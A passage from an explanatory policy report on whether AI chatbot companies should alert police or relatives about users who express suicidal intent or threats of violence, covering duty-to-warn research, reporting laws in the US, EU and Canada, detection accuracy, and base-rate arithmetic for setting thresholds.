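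Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of the homicide result. Two related studies had similar results, but Edwards worked on both. *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more suicides among teenagers in states with the laws and no effect among adults. Dillbary and colleagues studied liability for patients' suicides between 1981 and 2013. Suicides rose by 9.3% where states exposed psychiatrists but not other doctors to malpractice claims, while liability for other doctors reduced suicides by 10.7%. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists can turn away high-risk patients to avoid being sued, whereas other doctors cannot and so provide better care.

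Therapists' own reports make that explanation plausible. Within a year of the *Volk* decision, Kuszler and Price surveyed 217 clinicians in Washington, and half had already changed how they worked. Some screened out high-risk patients, questioned patients more closely about violence or turned to the police more readily. In interviews, others said they now probably asked for less detail, because a vague answer might oblige them to act. Clinicians who disliked the ruling had more reason to respond to the survey, so the true share who changed their practice may be lower. The insurers the researchers contacted had received no claims arising from the decision.

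Therapists in other states may also fear lawsuits more than the risk warrants. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier et al., 2010) found 70 appeal cases about the duty between 1985 and 2006, and plaintiffs won only six. Laws that required a warning seemed to protect clinicians better than laws that only allowed one, perhaps because a therapist who has followed a definite rule is easier to defend. If Edwards is right about homicides, laws that require a warning may also put other people in more danger.

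The effect of a warning also depends on what the police do with it. Guina, Dornfeld and Pinals (2022), in *A 20-year follow-up survey of police officers' experience with Tarasoff warnings*, surveyed 88 officers in Michigan. Half had received a warning from a clinician, and 96% of those had taken at least one step in response, most often telling other officers. But only 31% of all respondents said their station had a policy on such calls, and 10% knew of the *Tarasoff* case. The 88 volunteers may not be typical of the state's more than 17,000 officers. Guina and colleagues also note that a psychiatrist had warned police about James Holmes before he killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado.

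### From one patient to millions of users

Lior proposes a narrow duty to protect for AI companies and argues that it would be easier to justify than the therapist's, because users have weaker rights to confidentiality. But the therapist's duty rests on a relationship that therapist and patient both chose for treatment. Colin has only accepted a company's terms of service, and may have opened the chat to write a complaint about his shift.

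Therapists and chat reviewers also differ in training. Courts judge a therapist's decision against what a competent colleague would have done. People who review chats have no comparable profession, so a court would have no settled standard for judging a reviewer who dismissed Colin's message.

A reviewer also can't ask Colin whether he owns a gun, but ChatGPT could, since it is already talking to him. Asking might help to calm him down or to assess the danger. But a therapist tells patients in advance that some answers may lead to a phone call. If ChatGPT questioned Colin without that warning, it would be gathering evidence against someone who thought he was getting help.

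As Lior points out, a therapist treats a limited number of patients, while an AI company holds the private conversations of millions. A psychologist can spend an afternoon calling colleagues about Colin and see him again on Thursday. An AI company would need an enormous staff to do the same for every flagged user, and even a small error rate would send police to many harmless people. The company also has no treatment to offer afterwards.

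AI companies can apply some of what therapists have learned without having clinical training or a small number of patients. A company can disclose only as much as the danger requires, as the court in *Tarasoff* asked therapists to do. It can also consider who besides the police may need to know. OpenAI's published steps for a case like Colin's don't include warning Dave, so whether he hears of the threat depends on the officers who take the call. In Guina and colleagues' survey, 57% of officers had at least once passed a clinician's warning on to the person in danger.

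## What do reporting laws ask of online platforms?

A Californian therapist who heard Colin make a serious threat against Dave would have a duty to protect Dave. OpenAI has no such duty under American federal law, so it can choose whether to tell the police about Colin. Most of the laws that bind chatbot companies deal with other dangers. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material. A growing number of American states require companion chatbots, which can maintain a relationship with a user, to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. The European Union requires many online services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, and Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that covers suicide and violence in the same clause.

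| Law | Who it covers | Danger | Threshold | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency disclosure exception | Services that carry or store messages, though perhaps not chatbots | Death or serious injury to anyone, including the user | Good-faith belief that an emergency calls for disclosure without delay | Giving messages to the authorities: allowed |
| US child abuse reporting law | Online services | Child sexual abuse material, trafficking and enticement | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Report to a national tip line: required |
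| California and New York chatbot laws | Companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm | The user expresses it | Referral to a crisis service: required |
| Connecticut and Rhode Island chatbot laws | Companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm, and also harm to others or imminent violence | The user expresses it | Protocol for responding: required |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Services that store users' content | Crimes that threaten life or safety | Suspicion that one has happened, is happening or is likely | Report to police or judicial authorities: required |
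| Canada's present privacy law | Businesses | Emergencies that threaten life, health or security | Someone needs the information because of the emergency | Disclosure: allowed |
| Canada's Bill C-34, section 51 | Large chatbots | Suicide, self-harm and serious violence | Suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or badly injure someone | Interruption and referral to human help: required if the bill passes |
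| Canada's Bill C-34, sections 17 and 58 | Large chatbots and other large services | Death or serious injury to another person | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | Telling police: covered by guidelines. Disclosing the company's criteria: required, if it has any |

### A permission to call the police

The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that carry or store people's messages may reveal to the government. One exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a company hand over messages if it believes in good faith that it must do so at once because of an emergency in which "any person" could die or be badly hurt. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, points out that neither this Act nor any other American law requires such disclosure. Even if the Tumbler Ridge attacker had lived in the United States, OpenAI would have broken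 no American law by not reporting her.

"Any person" includes the user, so OpenAI could lawfully report Ruth, just as it could report Colin. OpenAI has chosen not to report cases like hers.

The exception requires the disclosure to be urgent, but the harm need not be imminent. A disclosure can be urgent months before an attack, for instance if the police could still stop someone from buying a gun. A company that raises a false alarm in good faith does not break the law.

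The exception covers disclosure only to the authorities, so it would not let OpenAI send Colin's messages to Dave, whom a therapist would usually warn. But the Act separately allows disclosure with the user's consent, and Ruth agreed to the notice when she named her sister. The Act also defines the authorities as American, so a company that sends messages directly to the RCMP has less certain protection.

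These limits matter only if the Act, which Congress passed in 1986, applies to chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI needs no exception under the Act, and its privacy policy and other privacy laws set the limits instead. OpenAI doesn't have to call anyone in either case.

### How Facebook used the permission

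Facebook has sent responders to suicidal users for years without any law requiring it to. In March 2017, it began testing software in the United States to find posts by people who might be about to kill themselves. The software analyzed both the wording of a post and the replies, because friends who write "Are you ok?" or "Can I help?" are often reacting to something worrying. Trained reviewers read the flagged posts and could show the person a list of helplines or, if the danger looked imminent, contact local emergency services.

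In November 2017, Facebook announced that it would extend the software to other countries and said the new detection had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. Meta's recent figure of more than 19,000 a year is much higher, but it counts referrals rather than people reached.

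So a large platform can send responders to people at risk of self-harm at scale, with human review and a threshold of imminent danger. But Facebook's task was easier than OpenAI's would be, because friends supplied some of the evidence that a post was serious, while only ChatGPT replies to Ruth.

Facebook published much less about what happened after the calls. We can't tell from its totals whether the programme saved lives without knowing how many visits found someone in danger and how many frightened someone who was safe. The company also left out the European Union when it extended the software. Data protection law there is stricter about health information, which a suicidal post can reveal.

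### A duty with no imminence test

American law does require online services to report one kind of content. Under section 2258A of Title 18, a service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs a tip line and passes reports on to the police. Van Dort gives the maximum fines as $850,000 for the largest services and $600,000 for others, and the fines rise for repeated violations. The law does not require services to search for the material.

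The duty applies even if nobody is in danger at the time, so a platform must report a photograph taken twenty years ago just as it must report one taken today. The section requires reports of apparent offences but makes reports of planned or imminent ones optional, which is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's test for violence.

As a result, NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because a change allowed companies to combine related reports. In 2023, NCMEC marked about 64,000 reports, fewer than two in every thousand, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same months of 2024. By comparison, it made a little over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

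Child abuse material is easier to detect than threats, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI sees hundreds of times as much child abuse as planned violence. Software can match an uploaded image against a database of known abuse material, often with near certainty, and no such database exists for threats. Legal incentives also differ greatly. A company that fails to report child abuse material risks a fine, while one that sends a needless report risks very little. For violence, a company decides for itself whether to report.

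Many of the reports are hard to use. For a 2024 study, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers, NCMEC staff and people at online platforms. They found that officers often could not tell which of two similar reports would lead them to a child in danger. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from 5% to 7.6%. Companies often left out details that would have helped. The statute leaves most of a report's contents to the company's discretion, although Van Dort describes them as compulsory. A company can therefore meet its duty with a report that gives an officer very little useful information.

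A single false alarm can also do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had investigated and found he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The software had correctly identified pictures of a naked child, but the context made them innocent. Context also distinguishes Colin's threat from a line in a play.

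Van Dort nevertheless takes this system as a model for threats of violence, with a panel of experts to sort the reports before any reach the police. The panel would need to be large if companies had to pass on every apparent threat without asking whether it was imminent or credible, because they would mostly report people who meant no harm, such as playwrights and angry customers.

### What the American states require

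State legislatures have written most of the American law on chatbots and users in crisis, and their first laws addressed suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed that October, forbids a company to run a companion chatbot without a protocol on suicide and self-harm, which the company must publish. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

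From July 2027, companies must also report annually how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports, which will fill a gap in what companies now disclose about self-harm. The count will cover only helpline notices, so it will not show whether a company alerted a relative or called an ambulance.

The California law does not address violence toward other people. The California State Senate's *SB 243*, a committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a protocol that was already limited to suicide and self-harm.

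New York legislators did consider violence. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), a March 2025 bill, would have required AI companions to have a protocol for users who express self-harm, physical harm to others or financial harm to others. It would also have let people sue if a violation led to someone else hurting them. According to Plural Policy's *A 6767* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill on 25 March and the Senate sent it to a committee.

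A narrower version became law through the state budget that May. The text now in force, published in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), covers only "suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". The attorney general enforces it. Penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

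But the wider bill would have done little for Dave. It specified only one step, a notice referring the user to a crisis service "such as a suicide hotline", whatever kind of harm the user had expressed. Claude responded in much the same way to the user who threatened to bomb Anthropic's office. The bill left companies to devise anything more suitable.

By 2026 a few states had gone further. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve companion chatbot laws in force or awaiting their start date. All twelve require a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also require one for harm to others or imminent violence. So Ruth's message would require a response under all twelve laws, and Colin's under two. The duty common to all twelve is to make reasonable efforts to refer a suicidal user to help, which is the lowest level of escalation.

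A Californian bill would also require companies to act at the next two levels. The California State Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026) summarises the bill as it stood in April 2026. If a user made several statements within 72 hours that they intended to harm themselves or others, the company would have to suspend the account until a person had reviewed the case. Software would have to judge each statement in context instead of just looking for keywords, and a human moderator would be responsible for deciding what happens next, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

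This would treat Ruth and Colin alike by applying to Ruth a step that companies now use mainly on people like Colin. The bill's drafters wanted the pause to interrupt a user's brooding and push them towards human support. For Ruth, it could do the opposite unless the reviewer was quick.

Lawmakers in other states have concentrated on what chatbots tell users. New Hampshire forbids online services, including AI chat programs, from encouraging a child to self-harm or commit a violent crime, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. A New York bill would bar features that promote self-harm or physical harm to others among minors, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026). These rules could matter to the families who accuse ChatGPT of encouraging a killer, but they don't specify what a company should do once a user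 has made a threat. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* has a separate column for harm to others, alongside the detection of harm, so legislators are at least proposing rules on harm to others.

Even for suicide, state laws are vague about thresholds. None of the laws reviewed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* sets a point at which a chatbot must end a conversation. Several require "evidence-based" detection methods, which leaves companies to work out when a sad remark counts as suicidal.

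A law may also not cover a company whose product falls outside its definitions. California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or office work, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that, so the law probably covers it. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have been trying to get states to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

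### The European duty to report suspected crimes

The European Union has come closest to requiring a report about someone like Colin. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The service must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. This duty covers crimes that have already happened, are under way or are likely to happen.

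The article applies to hosting services of every size, but only to suspected crimes. Van Dort's summary of it as a duty on large platforms to report serious threats to life or safety is wrong about size and omits the limit to crimes. Suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so Ruth's message would not trigger a report. Someone urging her to kill herself might, because many of those countries punish people who encourage or assist a suicide.

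Article 18's threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it requires a report on suspicion that a crime is likely, even if the crime isn't imminent. If Article 18 covers ChatGPT and Colin lived in Dublin, OpenAI might have to report him before he met its own published test. Peter's message would also qualify if the reviewer noticed the threat in it.

It is unclear how far Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps Colin's messages so that he can return to them, which fits that definition fairly well. A company could reply that it stores messages in order to generate answers, and that the definition was meant for social networks, online marketplaces and file storage. The case for hosting is stronger when a user publishes a conversation through a shared link. Treating ChatGPT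 as a search engine, a separate category in the Act, would not settle whether Article 18 applies, because the article covers only hosting.

A company also has to report only information it is aware of, and the Act imposes no general duty to monitor users. The company is clearly aware of Colin's chat if a reviewer reads it, but may not be if the chat is flagged and nobody opens the flag. As with American child abuse reports, a company that monitors its users less will therefore have less to report.

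### Canada's Bill C-34

Like American law, Canadian law now allows disclosure without requiring it. The federal privacy law for businesses lets a company reveal personal information, without consent, to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The recipient could be a relative or a police officer. If the person the information concerns is alive, the company must then tell them in writing without delay that it disclosed the information. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied promises to notify users this way after a police referral.

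The government introduced a broader bill on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would place duties on social media services and on chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, once they pass a user threshold that the government will set. It exempts private messages between people on social media but not private chats with a chatbot. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Osler, puts the maximum penalty for breaking the Act at 3% of worldwide revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater. Defying an order of the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could cost up to 5% or 20 million dollars.

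Section 51 imposes the same duty whether a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or badly injure someone. The chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction" and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. The service must also suit the situation, so a suicide hotline would probably not qualify in Colin's case. Companies would have to find services for people who are close to committing violence, which are much less common than suicide lines.

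The section still sets a slightly lower bar for suicide, because it covers *thoughts* of suicide but requires an *intention* to commit violence. A company could argue that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had not yet expressed an intention when she allegedly wrote that she sometimes thought about acting on her violent thoughts. Section 51 would clearly have applied if she had written the same about killing herself. Her alleged statement that she was going to attack a shopping mall would have met either standard.

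Under section 12, companies would not have to search their services for harmful content, but the bill's list of harmful content does not include suicidal messages. In practice, section 51 would require automatic detection of both dangers, because ChatGPT can't interrupt a conversation unless software first recognises what the user has expressed. Section 51 would not require a person to read anything, so a conversation could trigger it every night for months without anyone at the company knowing. Section 52 would let regulations add further steps for the same situations.

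### Police notification under the bill

The bill again treats self-harm and threats to others differently in its provisions on notifying the police. Section 58 would require each chatbot company to give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure "another individual". It would also have to include the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances.

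Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria could report that it has none. The phrase "another individual" excludes suicide, so OpenAI would have to disclose how it decides about Colin but not, under this clause, why it does not call the police about Ruth. Meta could leave its planned calls to emergency services for suicidal adults out of the count. A company would also have to explain in its plan how it complies with section 51, so the Commission would learn about helplines for both dangers but about police contact only for threats to others.

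The public would learn less than the Commission. Companies would have to publish their plans but leave out the circumstances of each notification and any other details about notifications that could harm a criminal investigation. The published version could still include the criteria, the totals and the names of the police forces, which is more than OpenAI disclosed with its figure of 200.

Section 17 goes a little further towards a common threshold by requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, what information it should send and how. The guidelines would apply where there are reasonable grounds to *suspect* a *risk* of death or serious injury to another person, and the section does not mention imminence. Under such a guideline, OpenAI might have decided to notify the police in June 2025, since some of its staff already wanted to.

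The bill does not require companies to follow these guidelines, however. The penalties that Osler lists apply to breaches of the Act, regulations and the Commission's orders. A company that considered a case in light of a guideline and decided not to call the RCMP would not appear to break the law by that decision alone.

The bill has not yet passed. In early November, Geist reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings. By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in whatever form it wants.

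The clauses on police notification have not been central to the debate. MediaPolicy.ca describes arguments over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, the age checks it would require and the definition of hate speech. When Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended the bill to the committee, he mentioned suicide, self-harm and Tumbler Ridge in the same sentence, but he was talking about hateful content on platforms. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general had welcomed the bill in June but complained that it fell short of what the province wanted.

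After Follman's report on the attacker's chats, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill. If C-34 passes, companies still won't know when they are expected to call the RCMP until the government sets up the Commission and the Commission writes its guidelines.

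## How well can either danger be predicted, and where should the line be drawn?

Canada's Bill C-34 would have a regulator write guidelines on telling the police about users where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk. Those words could cover a probability of one in two or one in ten thousand. The company policies don't give a probability either, yet every decision to alert a relative or call the police implies one. A sensible threshold depends on how often the people a company flags are dangerous, and on how much harm the company does when it acts on someone who is not.

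### Distress now and violence later

A self-harm flag can be useful without predicting what someone will do. When software flags Ruth's message, she is probably already in distress, so a helpline number or a call from her sister may do her good even if she would never have tried to kill herself. Colin's message matters mainly for what he will do on Monday, and if he was only venting, a visit from the police helps nobody. The value of a police referral therefore depends on how accurate the prediction is.

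The difference shrinks as the steps become more intrusive. Sending a responder to Ruth's home makes sense only if she is fairly likely to hurt herself soon, which also has to be predicted. Colin may be miserable as well as angry, in which case a supportive reply could help him whatever he does on Monday.

Distress like Ruth's is common among users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, counting only explicit signs. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called these estimates initial and warned that, because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) still cites the 0.15%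 figure. OpenAI's post has no matching estimate for users planning to hurt someone else.

### Can anyone tell who will attempt suicide?

Researchers have tried for decades to predict suicide, with poor results. *Suicide risk assessment* describes the best-known review, which Franklin and colleagues published in 2017. They combined 365 studies that followed people over time, covering 16 types of risk factor, from age and diagnosis to earlier suicide attempts. Any single factor predicted suicide only marginally better than chance, and predictions had not improved in 50 years. These findings apply less to clinical practice, because no therapist would judge a patient on one or two factors alone.

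Statistical models can combine many factors. In 2019 Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of suicide prediction models built on one set of data and tested on another. According to *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, they found that the models classified people accurately overall, but their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* puts the predictive value for deaths, meaning the share of flagged people who later died by suicide, at 1% or less in most of the models.

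A model can be accurate overall and still have a tiny predictive value because suicide is rare. Suppose one patient in 5,000 dies by suicide during a study, and a model identifies a group whose suicide rate is 20 times as high. The model has separated the patients well, yet 249 of every 250 people in its high-risk group do not die by suicide. Its predictive value is limited by the base rate, which is the share of the people being assessed who will carry out the harm.

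Even suicidal thoughts predict suicide less well than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites two reviews from 2011, one of psychiatric in-patients and one of people who had recently left hospital. In both, the odds of suicide among patients with suicidal thoughts were less than three times the odds among other patients. These comparisons probably understate how strongly suicidal thoughts predict suicide among ChatGPT's users, because the patients without such thoughts were also at high risk.

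Clinicians who meet the patient also often misjudge the risk of suicide. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Prediction is also difficult because people may think about suicide for years and then move to an attempt within days or hours.

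These findings mean that a company can't reliably identify the few suicidal users who will die. That isn't a reason to withhold a helpline from Ruth, because offering one doesn't require predicting whether she will kill herself. She has written letters and mentioned a day, which is stronger evidence than the risk factors in these studies, but many people who get that far don't go on to kill themselves.

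### Can anyone tell who will become violent?

Violence at first appears easier to predict than self-harm. A 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues in the medical journal BMJ examined tools that clinicians and courts use to judge whether someone will offend, using data from 73 samples and 24,827 people. In the typical study of violence, 41% of people rated as higher risk went on to commit a violent offence, and 91% of those rated as low risk did not.

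The 41% depends on who was in the samples, which consisted largely of prisoners and psychiatric patients. Almost a quarter of these people offended again during an average follow-up of about four years. The violence tools gave a higher-risk rating to roughly 92% of the people who became violent, but also to about 64% of those who did not. A tool with that error rate would flag hundreds of millions of ChatGPT's users. Fazel and colleagues concluded that, even for prisoners and patients, courts and clinicians should not decide whom to detain or release based on these tools alone.

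Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, replied that psychologists would predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. But the evidence has stayed weak. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed tools for people leaving secure hospitals. Staff in those hospitals use the tools routinely, but the reviewers noted continuing uncertainty about how much good evidence there was for them.

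### Passing threats and serious ones

American schools have developed a method, called threat assessment, that suits Colin's case better. Assessors start from something a student has said or done and judge whether the student is moving towards an attack. The method grew partly out of a 2002 study of 37 school attacks by the US Secret Service and the Department of Education, which found no useful profile of an attacker. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their target, and many people who make threats pose no danger.

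Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia turned this into a procedure. A school team interviews the student and any witnesses, then decides whether the threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intent, and an explanation or apology can settle it. A substantive threat reflects a continuing intention to hurt someone. Signs include a specific and plausible plan, repetition over time, attempts to recruit helpers, and physical evidence such as a weapon. If the threat is substantive, the team protects the intended victim, and in the most serious cases it also arranges a mental health evaluation and involves the police.

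In a field test in 35 schools, the teams handled 188 threats and settled about 70% of them as transient. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show that the procedure prevented any violence. It does suggest that trained people can dismiss most threats after a conversation, without a search or an arrest.

Colin's message could be either kind. A school-style team would ask him what he meant and his colleagues how he had been behaving. OpenAI's reviewers can do neither, though they may have months of his chats, which a school team wouldn't have. The threat is probably transient if he has written about Dave once, after a bad shift, but probably not if he has returned to Dave every week and asked last night what time the car park empties. The attacker at Tumbler Ridge allegedly kept returning to violence for months, which would count for more under a test of persistence than under a test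 of whether harm is imminent.

### How well software reads a conversation

A company has to find worrying conversations before anyone can assess them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Four of the six researchers worked for the company that makes Ash. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found suicide or self-harm content in six. A language model used as a judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Six of its eleven flags were therefore correct, a positive predictive value of 54.5%.

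That is a good result for a screening tool that passes cases on to people, but it rests on only six cases, so the judge's true catch rate could be as low as 54%. The wider audit also found 80 risky conversations that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, though the chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Some users' messages are hard for any classifier to interpret. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal feelings, and when the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it.

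The Ash audit did not cover threats to others. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested software for both dangers, using simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. Most of the researchers worked for Sword Health, the company behind the software. The software caught about nine in ten cases of each kind. The psychologists' labels confirmed every conversation it flagged for self-harm, but only 84% of those it flagged for harm to others.

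In those figures, a conversation counts as risky if even one psychologist thought so. When the researchers required a majority, the figure for harm to others fell to 55%, while performance on self-harm hardly changed. The psychologists evidently agreed less about what counts as a threat, so part of the problem is the judgement itself, which better software won't fix. About a third of the test conversations involved harm to others. The share is far smaller in ordinary use, so the predictive value would be far lower too.

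Most tests also make warning signs easier to detect than they are in real conversations by presenting them openly. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five warning signs. They gave six AI models the signs either all in one message or spread over 21 messages about everyday matters such as cooking. Four of the models met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. The other two, both Claude models, met it in 68–97% when the signs came together and 59–87% when they were spread out.

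Chatbots also often respond poorly to indirect signs of risk from teenagers. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm about 75% of the time. Both studies tested the models' replies, not any separate detection software a company may run, which could do better or worse.

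OpenAI's results suggest that gradual threats to others are harder to deal with than gradual signs of self-harm, at least within one long chat. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that its changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm but by only 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the smaller gain could also mean that replies to threats were better before the changes.

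### What schools have learned from monitoring software

Schools have used this kind of software on students for about a decade. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) found 14 companies that sell it. Ten advertised automatic flagging by AI, but only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags. Two offered to respond to a crisis themselves, which could include calling the police at their own discretion. The study relied on the companies' websites, and O'Daffer and Bloss found very little research on whether the products work.

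The available figures show many false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that a monitoring product called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in a Lawrence, Kansas, school district. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms about homework. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a rival product, GoGuardian, raises more false alarms than accurate ones. GoGuardian had flagged Bible verses for containing the word "naked". Jackson also cites a 2023 study by the research institute RAND that found little evidence that such tools prevent suicide.

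If a third of the alerts in Lawrence were worth looking into, that is a decent rate for a first step that takes little effort. A teacher who knows the student can often resolve an alert in a few minutes. A chatbot company has no teacher to send, so its false alarms are more likely to lead to a stranger reading private messages or an officer visiting the user's home.

### A worked illustration

A hypothetical example shows the effect of a low base rate. The number of users is close to ChatGPT's, and the other figures are guesses chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning a mass attack. Software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation, passing on 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones.

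| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by software | 108 | About 1.2 million | 0.009% |
| Passed on by reviewers | About 97 | About 12,000 | 0.8% |

Together, the software and the reviewers produce a final group in which people planning attacks are about 80,000 times as common as in the whole population. But if the company reported everyone in that group, the police would receive about 12,100 names, of which 97 would be people planning attacks, and another 23 planners would not be on the list. Reading 1.2 million conversations at five minutes each would also take the reviewers 100,000 hours, and the Pulitzer Center describes OpenAI's review team as tiny.

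Now suppose the same software looks for signs of suicidal planning, with the same error rates. If 0.15% of the 1.2 billion users show such signs, there are 1.8 million of them. The software catches 1.62 million and wrongly flags about 1.2 million others, so its predictive value is 57% before human review. This is higher than for mass attacks only because signs of suicidal planning are 15,000 times as common in this example as planning a mass attack.

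The 57% applies to distress, not death. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If the chatbot's users die by suicide at the world's average rate, about 2,000 will do so in a given week. Even if all 2,000 were among the 1.8 million people showing signs, only about one in 900 of that group would die by suicide that week.

### How likely is likely enough?

A threshold can be worked out from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is dangerous, *B* the benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the cost of acting if they are not. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it does more good than harm when

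*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The formula requires harms and benefits to be on a common scale. Suppose a needless helpline message does 1 unit of harm, a needless alert to a relative does 10, and a needless police visit does 100, while preventing a death does 1,000 units of good. Preventing an attack that would kill eight people, as at Tumbler Ridge, then does 8,000 units of good. These weights are moral judgements as much as estimates.

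| Step | Harm it would prevent | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | One death | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Contact alert | One death | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Police visit | One death | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Police visit | Eight deaths | 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |

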